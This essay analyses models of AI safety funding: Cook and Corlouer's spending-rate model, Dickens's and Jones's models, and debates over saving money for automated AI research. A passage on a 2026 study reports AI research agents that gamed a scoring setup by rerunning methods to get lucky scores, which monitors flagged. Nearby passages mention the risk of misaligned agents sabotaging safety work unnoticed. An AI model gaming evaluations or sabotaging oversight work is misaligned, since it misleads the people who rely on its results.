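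The same reasoning can help a funder choose which condition for success to work on. Suppose success requires three independent conditions, with chances of 10%, 50% and 50%, so that the overall chance is 2.5%. Raising the first from 10% to 20% adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance, while raising the second from 50% to 60% adds only 0.5. If each improvement costs the same, the least likely condition is the best one to improve.

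Ladish admits that his framing could still tempt people into comfortable improbabilities. People may also damage outs they haven't noticed while playing for those they know about. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* raises a similar concern. Its author thinks that futures with short timelines, a sudden jump in AI abilities and no alignment by default are mostly doomed, and that focusing on them draws people toward costly, uncooperative plans, such as building a single winning AGI project meant to be safe. The post blames this way of thinking for the creation of OpenAI. The author expects more cooperative plans to do better if any of those three conditions doesn't hold. A funder should therefore test a plan in the easier parts of World B as well as in the most frightening ones.

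### If safety work is doomed

In one online exchange, a participant argued that someone who thinks World C is nearly certain should give up on AI safety and donate to global health instead, since there is little value in concentrating on good outcomes that won't happen. Another replied that if AI safety fails and humans go extinct, the people whom global health charities save won't live long either. This convinced the first participant, although the second had said that the argument needed a worked example.

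If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years when AGI goes well and ten when it goes badly, a funder who puts success at 28% expects saving a child to add 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 10 = 24 years of life. Suppose the funder then becomes very pessimistic, with p_A at zero, p_B at 2%, p_C at 98% and Q still at 16%. The malaria charity's result drops to about ten years, a factor of 2.4, while the value of AI safety work drops by a factor of 25, in line with p_B. The reply was right that pessimism lowers the value of both, but it also makes global health about ten times more attractive relative to AI safety than before.

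That changes if a good AGI would greatly extend people's lives. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. With that figure in place of 60, turning pessimistic cuts the funder's estimate of the saved child's life expectancy from about 399 years to about 14, a drop by a factor of 28. Pessimism then lowers the estimated value of the malaria charity slightly more than that of AI safety. Pessimism about AI most favors causes whose benefits arrive within a few years, such as pain relief, because they depend least on what happens later.

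## When to spend: Cook and Corlouer's model

A funder who has set money aside for AI safety must decide how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer modeled this choice as a set of equations for a single funder and wrote a program that searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success.

### Money, research and influence

The funder has a stock of money, M, and divides each year's spending between research (x_R) and influence (x_I). The research stock, R, includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. The influence stock, I, is the degree of control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal connections or through legislation. The three stocks change as follows:

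dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) · R^(α_R) + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) · I^(α_I) · c + λ_I·I

Cook and Corlouer print a minus sign before the last term. Because their value for λ_I is negative, that sign would make influence grow by itself, which is the opposite of what they describe.

The growth rate of money, r, starts at 20% a year and falls toward 8.5%, roughly the historical return on American shares. The exponents η_R and η_I set how quickly returns diminish within a year. At their values of 0.3 and 0.2, doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research or 15% more influence. The α terms set whether an existing stock of research or influence makes further gains easier or harder. Cook and Corlouer set α to zero for research, and to 0.3 for influence because a trusted group finds it easier to win more trust.

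The stock of research shrinks by 3% a year. That rate is the optimistic end of Cook and Corlouer's guess that 1% to 30% of today's work on language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. The stock of influence shrinks by 25% a year because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others, so half of it is gone in under three years. The last term, c, accounts for competition for influence. It starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when a given amount of spending buys a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015.

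These numbers give a funder little reason to wait. Unspent money would grow about fourfold in the first ten years, but four times the money buys only 1.5 times as much research per year. The case for waiting is even weaker for influence, because if competition halves c, a funder must spend 32 times as much per year to gain influence at the same rate. Spreading a sum evenly over ten years produces about five times as much research as spending it all in one year, ignoring interest and decay.

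### From preparedness to a score

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, set at 0.6, and ρ controls how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, the scarcer stock limits the total more. Cook and Corlouer set ρ at 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but can't be solved without influencing developers. With that value, ten units of each stock give a preparedness of 10, while twenty units of research and no influence give only 3.6.

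The probability of success if AGI arrives at a given time is the logistic curve from earlier, with preparedness as the measure of effort:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the final score adds up the chances over all possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

The integral runs from the present onward. The funder's timelines, p(t), are a probability distribution over arrival dates. The discount rate, d, is 2% a year and mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the AI work useless. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one in 2022.

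Cook and Corlouer run the model with three levels of difficulty. Each level sets both the starting point on the success curve and its steepness, and the last two columns follow from those settings:

| Difficulty | Success if AGI came that year | l | Gain in Q from one more unit of preparedness | Units needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 |
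| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

The hard case is therefore much harder than it appears from the first column. A funder in that case starts only six percentage points below the medium case but has nearly three times as far to go. The medium setting is also less certain than it looks, because the appendix gives 0.15 as the best guess for l alongside the same 10%, which would reduce the distance from 22 units to 15.

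### How fast to spend

The program's best schedules mostly spend between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while Cook and Corlouer estimate that the actual rate is no more than 3%. The table shows the average spending from 2022 to 2030 for three median dates of AGI, and how much higher the best schedule scores than a policy of always spending 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty | Rate, 2030 median | Rate, 2040 median | Rate, 2050 median | Gain, 2030 | Gain, 2040 | Gain, 2050 |
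|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% | 8–9% | 5–6.5% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 1.6% |

The paper's text gives inconsistent figures for the hard case. One passage gives 8% for a 2040 median and 5% for 2050, and another gives 6.5% for 2050. A third gives 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050. These look like the right numbers in the wrong order, so the table above swaps them. The text also gives a gain of around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, about twice the 14.9% in the paper's table of gains. The lower number is safer to use because the paper's table covers every case on the same basis.

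Another pair of results is harder to reconcile. With hard difficulty and a 2030 median, the best schedule spends 35% a year. It does 12.3% better than the 4% policy and supposedly 15% better than spending only the interest. But interest starts at 20% a year, so the interest-only policy should be closer to the best schedule than the 4% policy is, and lose by less. Cook and Corlouer do call the 12.3% a lower bound, partly because the program may have missed a better schedule, and that may explain the discrepancy.

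All the gains are relative. If the 0.317 score that Cook and Corlouer report for their default budget is for the medium case with a 2040 median, a 14.9% gain means a rise from 0.276, or about four percentage points. That is still a lot for a change that costs no extra money. In the hard case with a 2050 median, though, the choice of schedule hardly matters.

Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate at every level of difficulty. The best rate in the hard case is the highest of all the cases with a 2030 median, but the lowest with a 2050 median. This is likely because returns increase along the lower half of the success curve. A funder with little time has to get as far up the curve as possible right away, while a funder with decades can let the money grow first.

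### What a larger budget buys

Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting capital, from a thousandth of their assumed $4 billion to ten times as much. Dividing each increase in capital by the increase in the score gives an average price per basis point:

| Starting capital | Score | Cost per basis point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 0.044 | $0.3 million |
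| $400 million | 0.092 | $0.8 million |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | $1.3 million |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | $2.0 million |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | $2.9 million |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | $12 million |

These prices apply within World B, so a donor comparing causes still has to divide them by p_B.

The price rises all the way down the table, even though the model's success curve is S-shaped. If the curve were logistic in money, a funder starting at 10% would get more from each extra dollar until Q reached 50%. But it is logistic in preparedness, which grows much more slowly than spending, and these diminishing returns outweigh the increasing returns on the curve. So a donor who accepts these inputs needn't worry that a small gift will be wasted if others don't bring the field to the steep part of the curve.

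The shape of the curve still affects the timing. Under the best schedule, a funder with ten times the money spends at a much higher rate, because it can go straight to the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money saves to reach that part later.

### When saving pays

Cook and Corlouer find that a wager on long timelines is seldom worthwhile. People with short timelines sometimes argue for this wager, saying they should prepare for futures in which AGI comes late because nothing can be done if it comes soon. For the wager to be worthwhile, the chance of success now must be low, the funder must be able to reach a steep part of the curve within a few decades, and the discount rate must be low. Influence must also either stay affordable or not matter much.

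Cook and Corlouer's example has a median AGI arrival date of 2030, but only a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence. At the example's steepness of 0.1, reaching a 50% chance of success takes 69 more units of preparedness, so spending quickly achieves little in the futures where AGI comes soon. A funder who can't reach the steep part of the success curve this century should spend steadily instead.

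Conversely, suppose the median forecast for AGI is 2050, but research can't replace influence, and influence decays quickly or is rapidly getting more expensive. The funder should then spend heavily now, as if AGI were close, because the chance to buy influence won't last. Cook and Corlouer thought this possibility deserved more study for the same reason.

### One policy for many sets of inputs

These results all depend on the values chosen for the model's 40 or so inputs. A month after publication, Cook added a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges, to find a spending policy that does well on average. The best constant spending rate is 4 to 6% a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best is about 8% before and 6% after.

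This recommendation is far lower than the 12% of the medium case, let alone 35%. Part of the difference is that a fixed rate has to suit late arrivals as well as early ones. Still, the 4% policy used as the poor alternative in the table of gains is at the edge of the best range here. The Monte Carlo run supports spending more than 3%, but gives little support for spending several times more. Cook warned that the run used few samples.

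Cook and Corlouer cite a second model as support for faster spending. It replaces money with capacity, a broader stock of things that grow, such as skills, staff and trust. The community can use up capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, like adding safety features to current systems. With a 2030 median, the best policy uses up 5 to 10% of capacity a year this way. With a 2040 or 2050 median, it uses up at most about 3%, so for those dates the model mostly favors building capacity.

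The main model leaves out some important things. Spending can't delay AGI, although many funders now pay for policy work that might. More capable AI doesn't make safety research cheaper unless the user adjusts the inputs by hand. Returns to spending stay the same over the years, whereas real grantmakers can fund small projects now and have more good options later. Money also grows smoothly, in proportion to what the funder already has. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady inflow from new donors and doubted that it would change much, but their budget was $4 billion.

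### When the influenceable share depends on the date

A fixed p_B drops out of the choice of schedule, but a p_B that varies with the arrival date does not. Writing p_A(t) and p_B(t) for the shares if AGI arrives at time t, the score becomes

U = ∫ [p_A(t) + p_B(t)·Q(t)] · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Spending doesn't affect the p_A term, so the best schedule is the one that maximizes

∫ Q(t) · [p_B(t)·p(t)] · e^(−dt) dt

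This is Cook and Corlouer's original objective with p_B(t)·p(t) in place of p(t). A funder can therefore use their program unchanged by entering adjusted timelines, which weight each date by the probability that AGI arrives then and that effort matters if it does.

Suppose a funder gives short timelines a 60% probability and long timelines 40%. It thinks p_B is 0.2 if AGI comes early, because most of those futures are already settled, and 0.6 if it comes late. Multiplying each probability by its p_B gives 0.12 for short timelines and 0.24 for long ones. Short timelines therefore get one third of the weight in planning and long timelines get two thirds, even though the funder thinks short timelines are more likely.

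The adjustment can reverse a decision. In this made-up example, a fast schedule mostly helps if AGI comes early, and a slow one mostly helps if it comes late:

| | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Q, short timelines | 6 points | 1 point |
| Rise in Q, long timelines | 2 points | 6 points |
| Average using believed timelines (60/40) | 4.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Rise in overall P(success) | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |

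Including p_B changes the better schedule from the fast one to the slow one. The weights also limit how far this funder should wager on long timelines. It should lean toward them without ignoring short timelines, which still carry a third of the weight.

A funder can easily count the same pessimism about early AGI twice. If AGI comes in two years, the funder will have had little time to prepare, but the model already accounts for that through a low Q. The early p_B should be low only if no available spending plan could have saved most of those futures. If governments and companies would solve the problem by themselves given twenty years, many late futures belong to World A, which lowers the late p_B, and the funder should give early arrivals more weight.

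### What better timelines are worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken view of when AGI will arrive. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to a medium one with a median of 2039, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. He found the best spending schedule for each timeline, then measured how badly it did if the other timeline was right.

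According to his summary, a funder that was nearly certain of the medium timeline raises the score by 40% if it becomes nearly certain of the short one and changes its spending to match. The reverse correction raises it by 20%. A worked example in the same post gives 35% and 20%. The analysis then reports larger gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, which contradicts the summary about which mistake is worse. The size of the gains seems more reliable than the ranking of the two mistakes. It is similar to the gain from replacing the 4% policy with the best schedule when AGI is near.

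Smaller changes in timeline beliefs matter much less. Shifting the probability of the short timeline by under ten percentage points, or from 40% to 60%, brings almost no gain. Using Cook's two timelines, the funder in the example above would move its planning median from about 2029 to about 2032 by cutting its weight on short timelines from 60% to one third. That is probably worth doing, but the benefit would be well below 20%. Cook also argued that the community was spending too slowly even for the medium timeline, so a donor didn't need to settle on a timeline before pushing for faster spending.

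Michael Dickens's earlier, simpler model also favors faster spending when timelines are shorter, but its spending rates are much lower. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on research. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain, and each follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for very large values. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

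In Dickens's model, spending peaks at 3% a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050. If AGI is expected in a decade, donors spend 5% a year for that decade and 1 to 2% a year afterward. If the median is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the difference between Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's comes from how they treat leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a dollar unspent when AGI arrives is wasted. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, and the share to spend each decade was much larger, sometimes all of the money. So a funder's choice between 5% and 30% depends partly on what its money would be worth after a successful AGI.

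### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's inputs are for October 2022. They estimated that $4 billion was available for AI safety by assuming that roughly 15% of the effective altruism movement's money was meant for it. The movement's money fell from $32.3 billion to $15.3 billion when Bankman-Fried lost his fortune in the collapse of his exchange. If the money for AI safety shrank in proportion, the score drops from 0.317 to roughly 0.22.

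The assumed growth rate also depended on his fortune. Cook and Corlouer chose 20% a year because the movement's money had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion. Without his fortune, it had grown to only $15.3 billion, or about 6% a year. Both corrections lower the model's best spending rate, but Cook and Corlouer found that it stayed above the community's actual rate even with 5% growth.

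The collapse caused harm that Cook and Corlouer's main model can't represent, because money in the model never suddenly disappears. Ajeya Cotra, who later led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people had been promised grants that might not arrive. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

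Timelines have moved in the other direction. When Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040. Cotra now expects AI that beats the best human experts at any job done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. For someone who agrees with her, the 2030 column of the results is the closer guide, because 2030 was eight years away in 2022. Its rates of 25 to 35% still shouldn't be copied directly, since they rely on the old figures for capital and growth.

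It is also difficult to tell how fast funders are spending by the model's standard until they decide how much of their wealth is for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments of more than $1 billion in 2026 equal about 5% of Tuna and Moskovitz's $21 billion. But if only 15% of that fortune were meant for AI, as in the 2022 calculation, the same commitments would equal almost a third of the available money.

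### Keeping money for AI labor

A newer argument for saving is that AI systems may soon do safety research themselves, so money held until then could buy far more of it. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes a period she calls crunch time, when AI has automated most AI research and much more powerful systems may be only a year away. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was paying human salaries, but at crunch time the best use of billions of dollars might be to rent computing power and have AI work on alignment, cyberdefense and protection against pandemics.

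Cook and Corlouer's model includes what they call a fire alarm, when the funder learns that AGI is a fixed time away and can spend part of its remaining money on a final push. Being able to spend 10% of that money over six months raises the score by 36%, and being able to spend 20% over a year raises it by 56%. The alarm also makes it optimal to spend faster before it goes off, which Cook and Corlouer hadn't expected.

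But these gains are a poor reason to hold billions. Cook and Corlouer expected panic and secrecy during the final months, so they gave last-minute research spending an exponent of only 0.05. At that value, a hundredth of the money produces about four fifths as much research, so the funder mostly needs a plan and a modest reserve. Cotra's proposal amounts to giving last-minute spending a much higher exponent, on the grounds that a funder can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher at once. Cook and Corlouer suggested a similar adjustment for users who expect capable AI tools before AGI.

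Cotra lists several conditions for the plan to work. There must be a period of at least six months or so in which AI is useful for safety work but not yet uncontrollable, and people must notice that this period has begun. The AI has to be good at more than improving AI, and trustworthy enough or closely enough supervised that it doesn't sabotage the work. She expects part of the work to remain slow even then, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and diplomats still have to meet in person.

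Outside funders may also struggle to get access to the best AI systems. A company with a large lead may keep its best systems to itself, or computing power may become too expensive for buyers. Cotra suggests holding shares in Nvidia and other AI companies, which should rise along with the price of computing, or even owning chips and renting them out until the funder needs them. Shares don't help if a company refuses to sell access, and owning chips helps only if the funder can get a good model to run on them. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together and still selling access when crunch time begins, but she is much less sure about later.

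Cotra advises starting now on things that take years to arrange, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or public acceptance of an international treaty, because AI will help least with those. She also thinks funders should regularly test which parts of their grantees' work AI can already do, since they may otherwise miss the right time to spend. Her interviewer suggested that a foundation might hesitate for months for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and Cotra agreed that this was plausible.

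### What automated researchers can do so far

The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The paper followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), a project on how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

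For each behavior, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and score it on several public tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. On all ten behaviors, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

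Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors that had human ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because only they could test and revise their methods. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts an average of 85% for the agents with 20% for the human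 proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The agents are still much cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting processors and supervision, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. At $4 an hour, running a thousand agents around the clock for a year would cost about $35 million. A funder could buy a great deal of this work today without first saving billions, although the price may be very different at crunch time.

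These results cover only problems with a reliable score, so they don't show that AI can do research whose success is hard to judge, where a misaligned agent could do the most damage unnoticed. The fixes may also have side effects. All ten methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the study's check for lost abilities was too coarse to reject those drops. The monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

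### How much to hold back

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about research still in progress, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for holding back most of the money for now. They think a philanthropist who takes powerful AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced it in. They also argue that AGI isn't a deadline for spending, because organizations will no longer be limited by how fast they can hire once AI can replace human workers. They therefore think most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion in AI progress.

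Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that a donor's impact depends on their share of all philanthropic money. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. If they wait until that money has grown to $10 billion, new donors who own AI stock will have grown richer too, and the $10 billion might be 1% of the trillion dollars given each year.

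That example exaggerates the future competition. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff gave away a tenth of their assets each year, they would give $37 billion, not the $100 billion the reply starts from. The argument also depends on new donors arriving, because nobody's share would change if everyone's money grew tenfold. If new donors do arrive, the argument holds even under a less extreme assumption about returns than strict proportionality. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research, the $1 billion gift in Manifund's example still buys about ten times as much as the later $10 billion.

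*We need unhobbled donors* also argues for spending early, on the grounds that 2026 offers political and recruitment opportunities that won't exist in 2028, such as the American midterm elections. Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate doesn't cover the loss of such opportunities, although their competition term captures part of it.

The two sides disagree less about immediate spending than their headline claims suggest. *Contra MacAskill* acknowledges that MacAskill would still fund current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The two sides may also have different goals. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* notes that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. Money that arrives after the danger has passed is worth nothing to a funder who counts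 only survival.

Suppose a funder can either spend a sum on research now or hold it until it has grown tenfold and spend it at crunch time. The later spending works only if a usable period occurs and someone will sell the funder AI labor. If research output is proportional to money, waiting is better whenever the chance that both happen is above 10%. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the money produces only twice as much research, so the chance has to be above 50%. With the fire alarm's exponent of 0.05, it has to be above 89%. Cheaper AI labor would lower all three thresholds, and many new donors would raise the last two.

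Nobody knows the exponent or the chance of access well enough to justify saving nearly everything. Strong diminishing returns also make an even split attractive. With an exponent of 0.3 and a 50% chance of access, spending everything now and saving everything produce the same expected research, while spending half now and saving half produces about 62% more.

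## How much to spend: Jones's model of removable risk

Cook and Corlouer take the AI safety budget as given, but Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, asks how large it should be if a whole society pays. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts by comparing AI to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, mainly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

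Jones also uses the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that amount is about 5% of GDP annually. This estimate counts only people alive today and assumes that money can remove the whole risk, an assumption that Jones's model drops.

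### The removable share

In the model, the probability that AI causes extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends on safety, x is what each person spends, and N is the number of people. The removable share, φ, is the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending would eliminate, and α measures how productive the spending is. As x grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the risk falls toward (1 − φ)δ0, the part that spending cannot remove.

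Jones doesn't sort futures into worlds, but subtracting his formula from 1 does it for him:

P(success) = (1 − δ0) + φδ0·(1 − e^(−αNx))

This is p_A + p_B·Q, with the exponential success curve described earlier as Q. His baseline has a δ0 of 1% and a φ of 0.5:

| | In Jones's model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 − δ0 | 99% |
| World B | φδ0 | 0.5% |
| World C | (1 − φ)δ0 | 0.5% |

φ differs from p_B, the influenceable share, because it is a fraction of only the futures that go badly without safety spending, while p_B is a fraction of all futures. If φ is 0.5, p_B is 0.5% for someone who puts the starting risk at 1% and 25% for someone who puts it at 50%.

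### Setting the budget

People in the model divide their income, y, between consumption, c, and safety, x. They choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it comes later. One more dollar for safety costs them u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar of consumption, and raises their chance of survival by −δ′(x). At the best budget the cost and the benefit are equal:

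u′(c) = −δ′(x)·βV

Differentiating the risk formula gives δ′(x) = −φδ0·αN·e^(−αNx), so

u′(c) = φδ0 · αN·e^(−αNx) · βV

The right side is p_B times the marginal gain in Q times the value of success. A donor uses the same product to compare AI safety with other causes, but Jones uses it to compare safety spending with people's own consumption.

To solve the equation, Jones needs a value of life. He starts with $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. That figure is for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, so he reduces it by a quarter because the danger comes ten years from now. After discounting at 1% a year, the value is about 120 years' worth of consumption.

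The ten years are the model's T, the time before the danger arrives. People spend the same share of GDP on safety in each of those years, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't.

Jones sets productivity by asking what fraction of the removable risk a full year's GDP would eliminate. He sets this fraction, ξ, at one half, so αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ) = 6.93. The first year's GDP halves the removable risk, the second halves what is left, and so on. In Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.75%.

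With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It eliminates two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

### How the budget depends on φ

Because φ and δ0 enter the equation only as a product, the best budget depends on p_B rather than on either of them alone. Sorting five of Jones's cases by p_B shows this:

| φ | δ0 | p_B | Best budget, share of GDP per year | Risk left |
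|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 0.80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.00% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

Lowering ξ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the best budget to 7.2%, because the money achieves too little. Raising it to 0.8 also cuts the budget, to 12.5%, because people can stop spending sooner. If the danger is 20 years away, the best budget is only 10.2% a year. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the best budget rises to 29.5%.

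Returns are highest for the first dollar, so if that dollar isn't worth spending, none is. Setting x to zero in the equation shows that the best budget is nothing when

φδ0 · αN · βV/u′(y) < 1

At the baseline, the left side of the condition is φ × 0.01 × 6.93 × 122, or about 8.5φ, so spending nothing is optimal when φ is below about 0.12. Jones simplifies the condition by replacing αN, which is 6.93, with ξT, which is 5. This raises the threshold to about 0.16, a large enough difference that the exact condition is better here.

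The threshold on φ depends on the starting risk, δ0, because the condition is that p_B exceeds 0.12%. At a δ0 of 5%, a φ above 0.024 is enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Just above the threshold, the best budget rises very quickly, from about 0.2% of GDP at a φ of 0.12 to 1.1% at 0.13. According to Stanford GSB (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026, at most $2 billion, is about 0.006% of GDP. That budget would be optimal only if φ were within a ten-thousandth of the threshold; it is too much for lower values and far too little for higher ones. Spending $2 billion hardly moves a society along Jones's curve, so if the first billion is worth spending, the next hundred billion almost certainly are too.

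### Ten million guesses

To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. He let δ0 range from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely.

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%. When Jones let δ0 go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 12.8%.

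Jones has no evidence about φ, so these percentages are of little use for judging how likely large budgets are to be right. Someone who knew only that φ is a fraction would draw it evenly from 0 to 1, as Jones does. The Jeffreys prior, which Forethought used for its chance of flourishing, is another reasonable way to represent ignorance. With the other inputs at their baseline values, φ falls below the threshold 12% of the time with an even draw and 22% of the time with the Jeffreys prior. A pessimist who thinks that either the technical problem is solvable or no amount of money will help would put even more weight near zero.

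Each run gives the best budget for people who know the inputs, so the 33.1% is also not the probability that a society should spend nothing. Real people have to choose a budget before they know the inputs. If they are unsure only about φ and δ0, they need just the average of the product φδ0, because the expected benefit of spending is proportional to it. In Jones's ranges that average is 0.5%, the same as at the baseline, so they should spend 15.8% of GDP, even though they may later discover that none of it could have helped.

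### Counting all ten years

A more basic problem is that these budgets cost more than the protection they buy is worth. At the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or 1.58 years' income, to reduce their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of a life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. The model treats income and consumption as the same thing, so people pay roughly four times what the protection is worth to them.

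The error is that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Dividing the value of life by T corrects this and raises the threshold for p_B tenfold, to about 1.2%. Since p_B can't exceed δ0, a society that puts the starting risk at 1% should then spend nothing, whatever the value of φ. Most of the ten million runs would also give zero spending.

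The conclusion can still hold at higher risks. After the correction, a best budget of 15.8% of GDP requires a p_B of 5%, the value for someone who accepts the survey's 10% risk and thinks half of it is removable. With a starting risk of 5%, half of it removable, the best budget is 8.3%. Jones chose 1% to be conservative, but that is too low to support his result under his assumptions about productivity.

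These figures come from the March 2025 draft. The August slides repeat its formulas and results, and the abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the main claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. The slides end with a lower figure, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year.

### What a basis point is worth

The general case for spending more doesn't depend on Jones's equation. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves, in expectation, 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. If each life is valued at $10 million, the American government should be willing to pay $340 billion for that reduction.

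Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones describes it, they show that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to reduce existential risks without giving any weight to future generations. A government can therefore accept the argument without accepting longtermism, the view that the far future should count heavily in today's decisions.

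The government still has to find a way to reduce risk by one basis point for less than $340 billion. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces risk by 25 basis points, at about $1.2 trillion each. Cook and Corlouer's inputs imply a price of about $2 million per basis point within World B, or $400 million for someone whose p_B is 0.5%. That $400 million is about 3,000 times lower than Jones's price, and neither estimate is based on measurements of what safety spending has achieved.

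Suppose a thousandth of a year's GDP, about $31 billion, were enough to halve the removable risk. With the units corrected and Jones's other baseline inputs unchanged, the best budget would be about 0.09% of GDP, or $27 billion a year. This is far below 15.8% but still about 15 times the 2026 philanthropic total. So a society that considers the risk small should spend much more than it does now only if safety work is far more productive than Jones assumes.

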